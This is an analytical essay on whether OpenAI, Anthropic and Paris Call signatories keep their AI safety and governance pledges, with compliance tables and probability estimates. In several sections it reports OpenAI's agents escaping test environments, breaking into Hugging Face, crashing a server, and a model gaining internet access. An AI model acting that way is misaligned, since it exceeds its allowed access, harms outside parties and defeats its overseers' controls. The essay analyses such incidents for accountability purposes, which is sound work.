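The most thorough account of OpenAI's compliance comes from its critics. In September 2026, staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments for Not For Private Gain. Even after this close review, they could confirm compliance with only five, which they rated "compliant". They rated eight "presumed compliant", meaning that they had seen no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. They rated three "potentially noncompliant", one "partially compliant" and one uncertain, and the other two were not yet due.

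The table sorts the main promises by who is in a position to check them.

| Who can check? | Promise | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Keep both headquarters in California | Kept |
| Anyone | Publish OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles | Kept |
| Anyone | Have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Kept in September 2026 |
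| Anyone | Publish a report on progress toward the mission at least annually | No report seems to have appeared |
| The attorney general | Meet the attorney general's office regularly and keep it informed | Nothing public about the meetings |
| The attorney general | Give 21 days' notice of the largest changes | No such change is known |
| The attorney general | Give the safety committee a contractual right to approve safety decisions | The contract is not public |
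| People inside OpenAI | Let the safety committee halt releases | The committee's chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
| People inside OpenAI | Give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Critics found no staff dedicated to oversight |
| People inside OpenAI | Consider only the mission in safety decisions | Unknown |

### The second director

OpenAI met the agreement's clearest deadline about seven weeks early when it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded a research organisation in the same field, and advises the US government on testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

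The critics behind the report card call this appointment the "bare minimum". They also suspect it was a public relations move, since it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They are right that OpenAI appointed only as many directors as the clause required. But the clause would have let OpenAI appoint almost anybody, including another bank executive like the two who had joined both boards in July. OpenAI chose someone who takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and who has questioned whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. An unwilling company would probably have preferred someone less likely to challenge it, so the choice of director is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness than the fact that it appointed one. The timing weakens that evidence, because by then OpenAI needed to reassure people about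 safety.

Under California's clause, at least one "current" director must serve only on the Foundation's board. On a strict reading, someone already on both boards in October 2025 should have left the company's board. The requirement in Delaware's summary is only that two directors not sit on the company's board, and the critics accept that Christiano counts. A challenge on this point would probably fail, and the boards would overlap almost as much either way.

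### The missing report

OpenAI does not seem to have published a progress report, although outsiders can check for one at least as easily as they can check an appointment. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report around October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation listed no such report among its news on 23 November.

It is unclear whether OpenAI is late. The clause on reports requires one "at least annually" but doesn't specify when the first is due, whereas the clause on the second director had a clear deadline. If the year began when the restructuring closed, the report was more than a month overdue by early December. If one report per calendar or financial year is enough, OpenAI may still have time.

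The report would also have to come from the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Bret Taylor described how the Foundation was starting to use its new resources, but an account of charitable grants would not show whether the business was serving its mission. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, describes what it is doing for the public in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A company can fill such a report with its successes, so publication alone would prove little. OpenAI's report will be most useful if it covers what Not For Private Gain has asked for, such as when the safety committee used its powers and whether it knew about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

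### Two requests to delay a model

The best evidence that one of OpenAI's more demanding promises is working emerged by chance, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had to testify in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. When asked about resistance, he described none.

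This is more informative than an office address because delays can cost a company sales. It is also sworn testimony, though the witness has an interest in showing that the committee matters. But nobody has published how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Those details matter because a two-month delay during a close race with a competitor would test the arrangement far more than a few days' delay to finish a report.

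It also isn't clear that the agreement caused the delays. The committee already had its powers under a September 2024 board resolution, and the memorandum describes its right of approval as "consistent with current practice". Some or all of the delays may have come before the October 2025 agreement. If so, they are somewhat better evidence of willingness to delay, but weaker evidence that the promise added anything.

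### Deciding for the right reasons

Not For Private Gain considers the duty to think only of the mission in safety decisions the most important concession. It is also the hardest to check, because it concerns the directors' reasons. Suppose the board approves a release after a brief discussion. The minutes might look the same whether the directors had concluded that the model was safe or were thinking about next quarter's revenue.

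The critics rate this promise "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack. They point out that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

These decisions look poor in hindsight, but they are weak evidence of a breach. The clause applies to directors, and no public evidence shows that any director took part in the decisions or knew about them. People can also make bad decisions for good reasons. The events suggest that a rule about how directors reason achieves little if the important decisions are made without them.

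Even if outsiders could know the directors' motives, the duty would also be weak because OpenAI's mission is broad enough to support arguments for speed. Its Charter states that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society, and OpenAI warned in its letter to Bonta that if it could not compete, "its ability to ensure beneficial AGI will be compromised". A director who accepts this could vote to release a risky model quickly in the belief that the world is safer if OpenAI wins. That vote would comply with the duty as long as the director did not consider shareholders' interests.

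OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four outside groups would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The groups may be able to establish whether the monitoring works, which would indirectly show whether the safety committee is doing its job. The arrangement is voluntary, though, and OpenAI could end it without breaching the memorandum.

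### Resources, independence and information

The memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever services the Foundation "reasonably requires", and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. That is a strong right if the Foundation uses it, but the company breaches nothing by failing to provide investigators the Foundation never asked for. The critics' report card therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly.

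So far it does not seem to have asked for many. Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff working on oversight, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The committee's part-time directors need help supervising the safety engineers, even if OpenAI can reasonably say that those engineers belong where the models are.

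The clause on independent directors has a similar problem. If independence only means not working for the company, the board easily meets the requirement, since Altman is the only director who does. The critics also count financial ties, and note that the two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to the report card, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, also hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. None of this proves a breach, because the board decides who is independent and outsiders don't know how it handled the conflicts.

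The critics are less persuasive about OpenAI's mission statement. The report card accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. Fortune (2026) did report that the mission on OpenAI's tax form for 2024 omitted the word "safely", which had appeared in all its earlier tax filings. But OpenAI's promise was to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation, not the wording on its tax form. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, rates that promise as kept.

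California Attorney General Bonta's office has the right to information that the public lacks, but it may not be getting all of it. OpenAI promised in the memorandum to give the office "timely information about its operations". When California sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, it named both the company and the Foundation as defendants. The office alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If the allegation is true, OpenAI has withheld information from the only outsider entitled to check much of the agreement.

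### The founding promises

Musk's lawsuit was about much older promises. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman explaining in 2017 why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." OpenAI's articles of incorporation ruled out working for anyone's private gain. Lévesque notes that its Charter still says OpenAI's primary duty is "to humanity".

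These promises were far more ambitious than anything in the memorandum. Musk argued that OpenAI had broken them. OpenAI said that it had only changed its structure to pursue the same mission, and that Musk wanted to help his own company. In May 2026 the court dismissed the suit because Musk had filed it too late. It didn't decide who was right, so the case should count as neither a kept nor a broken pledge.

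The attorneys general were better placed than Musk to enforce the founding promises. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case everybody. She and Bonta could have fought the restructuring in court, with an uncertain result. Instead, they accepted narrower promises that named a court and, in a few cases, a date. In exchange, OpenAI could drop the cap on investors' returns, which had limited how much private owners would receive if the company became enormously successful.

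Replacing broad promises with specific ones may have been sensible, since a promise to serve humanity is hard to enforce. If OpenAI had failed to appoint a second director by the end of October 2026, the date of the breach would have been clear. But the founding promises covered what OpenAI would do with its power and profits, while most of the replacement clauses that have a clear test cover board seats and written notices.

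### The clauses that would cost OpenAI something

OpenAI has so far kept the promises that were clear and easy to keep, but a company that didn't want to keep its promises would probably have kept these too. Suppose that, in OpenAI's position, 99% of companies that wanted to keep their promises would have appointed the second director on time, and 95% of those that didn't. The appointment would then raise the probability that OpenAI wants to keep its promises from 40% to only 41%.

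The promises that could require OpenAI to give up a great deal have hardly been tested in public. In one, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. California's memorandum requires the company to "publish" the Charter and describes its contents as principles the company will use, so a court could order OpenAI to put the document back on its website much more easily than it could order it to help a competitor.

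A sale of shares to the public will be a better test of the Foundation's control. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one. New investors often want a vote, but the company needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates any more shares with a vote on directors. If the plan would materially reduce the Foundation's rights, the attorneys general must also be told beforehand.

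The Foundation could then have to choose between its power over the company and a higher price for its shares. Nine of the 11 Foundation directors who would make that choice also sit on the company's board. Outsiders should at least be able to see the result, because a company selling shares to the public has to tell investors who elects its directors, and investors can sue if that information is false.

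## Estimating the chance that a pledge will be kept

Someone who relies on a pledge needs to know how likely the company is to keep it, and willingness is only part of that. Willing companies sometimes fail, and unwilling ones often keep a pledge to avoid a penalty. One formula covers both cases:

chance of keeping = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Here *w* is the chance that the company is willing, *a* is how often willing companies keep pledges like this one, and *b* is how often unwilling companies do. The timing of the pledge helps estimate *w*. The harm a company would suffer from a breach mainly affects *b*, because an unwilling company keeps a pledge only while that harm would outweigh the gain from breaking it. The record of similar pledges can be used to check the result, and the pledge's text determines what counts as keeping it.

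### Why a forced promise can be safer

Suppose willing companies keep 90% of their pledges and break the rest because of mistakes, changes of management or unforeseen costs. Suppose also that unwilling companies keep 20% of theirs when nobody can enforce them, mostly because those pledges turn out to cost little, and 80% when there is a strong enforcer. The table combines these invented figures with the earlier estimates of willingness, 80% for a pledge made without pressure and 43% for one made under heavy pressure.

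| Pressure when the company pledged | Enforcer | Willing and keeps it | Unwilling and keeps it | Chance of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.0% | 4.0% | 76% |
| None | Strong | 72.0% | 16.0% | 88% |
| Heavy | None | 38.7% | 11.4% | 50% |
| Heavy | Strong | 38.7% | 45.6% | 84% |

A promise that a regulator forced out of a company and can enforce has an 84% chance of being kept, compared with 76% for one that the company volunteered and nobody can enforce. The pressure makes the company's motives harder to judge, which lowers the chance by 26 points if nothing else changes. Making the promise enforceable in court raises it by 34 points, because most of the unwilling companies then keep it too.

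The table also suggests where research is most useful. With a strong enforcer, raising the chance that the company is willing to keep its pledge from 43% to 80% adds only four percentage points to the chance that the pledge is kept, so a reader who has confirmed that the enforcer is strong can mostly set aside the company's motives. If there is no enforcer, the outcome depends almost entirely on those motives.

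If enforcement weakens so much that unwilling companies keep fewer than about 65% of forced pledges, a voluntary pledge becomes the safer one. Suppose these companies keep 80% of forced pledges while the enforcer is fully active and 20% once it is gone. The forced pledge is then safer only if there is at least a 76% chance that the enforcer is still active. If the enforcer has a 10% chance of losing interest each year, the chance that it is still active is 81% after two years and 73% after three. Someone who needs a pledge to hold for five years might therefore do better with a voluntary one.

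The record of consent decrees and undertakings is a useful check on the 84%. That figure is close to the 80% starting estimate for a defined act that an authority can verify, but far above the 40% for going ten years without seriously breaching a promise not to do something profitable. Lowering *b* alone isn't enough, since it would have to fall to about 2% to give 40%. The figure for willing companies, *a*, also has to fall, because over ten years managers leave and engineers make mistakes. With *a* at 60% and *b* at 25%, the formula gives 40%.

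### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has no deadline or penalty. But no company can quietly revise its text, because Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) are official copies, and the Dutch government published another.

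Sources disagree about who signed the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Anyone who wants to hold Sakana to the declaration should first confirm that it signed.

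The promises in the declaration differ a good deal in how much they commit a company to:

- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changes nothing can reply that its existing practices were appropriate. Hardly any conduct would count as a breach, so a probability for this clause would mean very little.
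- Developers will implement mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The verb is firm, but a developer can already stop a job on its own computers, and the declaration doesn't require anyone to test the mechanism. At least 90% of the signatories will probably be able to say they have kept this one.
- Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This requires nothing new until an authority sets a standard, and the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based, did not sign.
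- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, and create a public repository.

The last promise is the best one to forecast because outsiders can see whether it is kept. A fair test is whether a typical company that signed has published findings in a common format by the end of 2027.

Google and Meta did not sign, so refusing was possible, and a signature is some evidence that a company is willing to keep the promise. The chance that a signatory is willing is roughly 50%. If the signatories agree on a format in time, perhaps 85% of willing companies and 30% of unwilling ones will use it, or 58% overall. If they don't, almost no company can keep the promise. With a two-in-three chance of a format, the estimated chance that a signatory keeps the promise is 38%.

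A range of 25% to 55% seems reasonable. It depends most on whether we assume governments and companies can agree on a technical standard, which has little to do with any one company's sincerity. The closest precedent is the White House commitments of 2023, where five of the 16 signatories (31%) were credited with reporting safety evaluations.

### OpenAI's promises after July

OpenAI made several promises after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of models across its research systems, and rewriting its safety rules. It also paused its largest planned training run and restarted it ten days later.

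On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time until 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current controls. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, a central system can halt a job, and a model must pass one review before staff use it and another before release.

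The September incident came a month after OpenAI promised to tighten network access. It is a reason to expect that even a willing company would sometimes fail to do this, so 80% is a better figure for *a* than 90%. The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was unwilling, since the company may still have been installing the new controls.

The pledge counts as kept if every frontier training run at OpenAI still has these controls, or stricter ones, in December 2027. OpenAI promised them after a serious incident, so the chance that it is willing is perhaps 45%. An unwilling OpenAI would still have reasons to keep them, since California is suing it over the July attack and no company wants uncontrolled agents on its own computers. If *b* is 65%, the estimate is 72%.

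The estimate depends most on *b*. If the suit ended soon without a court order, an unwilling company might keep the controls only 30% of the time, and the estimate would fall to 53%. The estimate therefore ranges from roughly 50% to 75%.

Outsiders can't see these controls, so a year without reported breaches would not prove that the pledge was kept. If outsiders would learn of only half of all breaches, such a year would raise the estimated chance that the pledge is being kept from 72% to 84%. If they would learn of nine in ten, it would raise the estimate to 96%. The outside groups that OpenAI has invited to examine its monitoring could increase the share of breaches that become known from half to nine in ten, provided the groups can publish what they find.

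OpenAI's promise to rewrite its safety rules is harder to judge because the company decides what the new rules contain. In the framework that California can enforce, OpenAI wrote that it will "continue to use and evolve" the older Preparedness Framework. Abandoning the older document would arguably break that promise, but "evolve" allows almost any rewrite. A reader should check whether the new version still requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the top risk level without adequate safeguards.

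Elsewhere OpenAI promises to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, and to "advocate" for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It will very probably keep the promise to advocate, because advocating requires little of a company. For the same reason, keeping that promise would be weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

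Anthropic set out who would control it in the share filing of 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

- Class A is for the public, with one vote per share.
- Class F is a single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose.
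- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of the board.
- Class E is for other employees, who vote only on certain limited matters.
- Class N has no vote unless the law requires one, and belongs mainly to business partners.

Public investors can't vote the trust's directors out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

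It is harder to establish who can change the trust. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders served as a safeguard and that the required size would grow over time. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

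The size of the required majority matters a great deal because it determines how many of the public's votes the founders need. If a change took 75% of the general vote, for example, they would need half of the public's votes in addition to their own, and at 90% they would need four-fifths. If the employees' consent is the real obstacle, the trust's safety depends on people who often joined for the mission but also tend to own shares.

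A first test is whether the trust can still elect a majority of the board at the end of 2029, on terms no weaker than today's. Anthropic created the trust years before it went public and kept it when it did, which is good evidence that it is willing to keep the arrangement. But the founders' 50.1% makes the trust less of a sacrifice for them, so a 70% chance that the company is willing seems fairer than a higher one. If willing companies keep such an arrangement 90% of the time and unwilling ones 60%, the chance that the trust passes this test is 81%. That estimate ranges from about 70% to 90%, depending mostly on how hard the trust is to amend.

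That estimate covers only whether the power survives, but the public cares more about whether anyone would use it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it has to work through the directors it picks. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust chooses four of seven directors, but loops found one of those four seats empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote that split along those lines.

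Formal power can also fail when a board uses it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back after four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Guardians with secure powers may also use them badly. Fortune (2026) reports a warning about the "Ben & Jerry's risk", which is that such guardians achieve the opposite of what they intend. The name refers to the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission.

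A second test is whether Anthropic's board would delay a release, even if that seriously hurt the business, if the company's own safety staff or outside reviewers concluded that the model wasn't safe enough. This estimate keeps the 70% chance that the board is willing to do so. Even a willing board may hear of the problem late, or decide that a delay would only help a less careful rival, so the estimate assumes it would act 60% of the time, and an unwilling board 10%. That gives a 45% chance of a delay. Changing the 60% to 40% or 80% gives a range of roughly 30% to 60%, which is mostly a guess.

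Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests narrowing the estimate by observing whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a company misses a revenue target.

| Promise and date for judging it | Estimate | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call signatories publish findings in a common format (end of 2027) | 25–55% | Agreement on a format by mid-2027 | No draft format after a year |
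| OpenAI keeps its training controls (December 2027) | 50–75% | A court order that names the controls | A settlement that omits them, or another model reaching the internet |
| Anthropic's trust keeps its power over the board (end of 2029) | 70–90% | Published terms that make amendment difficult | A proposal to loosen the terms, or trust seats left empty for months |
| Anthropic's board accepts a costly delay when safety requires it (end of 2029) | 30–60% | A delay in a quarter when revenue falls short | A release over the objections of an outside reviewer |

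### Revising the estimate

An estimate is more useful if its author writes it down with a date and decides beforehand what would change it, because bad news is otherwise easy to explain away.

Early deadlines are the first chance to learn something. Suppose there is a 43% chance that a company is willing, and it owes the public a safety report by 1 March. In this invented example, 70% of willing companies publish within a week of the deadline and 95% within six months. For unwilling companies the figures are 40% and 60%. The chance that the company is willing then becomes:

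- 57% if it publishes within a week
- 27% if it is still silent after a week
- 9% if it is still silent after six months

Silence after a due date is therefore stronger evidence than punctuality, and it gets stronger the longer it lasts. But silence can be counted as evidence only if the due date is clear. OpenAI's missing progress report is hard to judge because the agreement doesn't say when the first one is due. In such cases, the reader should decide in advance on the latest date that a reasonable reading allows. Deadlines that take no effort or sacrifice to meet deserve almost no weight, whether they are met or missed.

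When a company amends a pledge, the reader should record what happened to the old promise and make a new estimate for the new text. It also helps to allow for amendments in advance. Google DeepMind replaced two successive versions of its framework after about seven months each. At that pace, a clause goes through five revisions in three years. If each revision has a one-in-five chance of loosening the clause, it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through all five without being loosened, even if the company always follows the version in force.

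Departures are harder to interpret, because people leave companies for many reasons. One resignation from a large safety team is normal turnover, but several within a month are a serious warning if the people leaving complain that they could not get the resources they had been promised. An example is the 2024 resignation of both leaders of the OpenAI team with the 20% computing promise. The reader can also check whether the replacement has the same budget and access to the board. At Anthropic, some departures would make the trust more powerful. If five of the seven founders left their voting company, their special share would disappear after 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so investors would need longer to replace it.

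A company's behaviour is most informative after the pressure has lifted. While a strong enforcer is watching, 90% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones keep the pledge, so seeing a company keep it raises the chance that the company is willing only from 43% to 46%. Once the enforcer has gone, 90% and 20% keep it, so seeing a company keep it raises that chance from 43% to 77%. But the estimated chance that the company will keep the pledge has to fall from 84% to 50% on the day the enforcer leaves, before anyone has seen how the company behaves without one.

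### Common errors

Pressure is easy to count twice. The 43% already accounts for it, so someone who cuts that figure to 30% because "they only signed to end the lawsuit" is double-counting, and would put an unenforced pledge at 41% instead of 50%. People also double-count in the company's favour when they assume that a regulator who forced a promise will enforce it indefinitely.

A legal document also doesn't prove that a company will comply. Facebook was under a federal order while outside apps collected its users' data, and Anthropic's trust could have a permanent right to choose most directors and still leave a seat empty. The 80% estimate for unwilling companies assumes an enforcer that can detect a breach and wants to act on it. If there is a court but nobody reports breaches to it, 40% may be more realistic, which lowers the estimated chance that a forced promise will be kept from 84%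 to 62%.

A third error is to score an amended promise as kept. Anthropic did not breach the text of its policy when it removed its commitment to pause, but anyone relying on that commitment could no longer do so. A base rate should record such cases separately as withdrawn promises, and count them as failures when it is used to judge whether someone could have relied on the promise. Leaving them out would make companies that often rewrite their promises look more reliable than they are.

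X's permanent undertaking to the Irish High Court deserves better odds of being kept than the Paris Call's clause on outside testing, because a regulator can take X back to court, while nobody can show a breach of the clause. Dismissing every pledge alike would ignore this difference. It would also remove a willing company's reason to make an enforceable promise, since accepting a penalty would earn it no more trust than issuing a press release.
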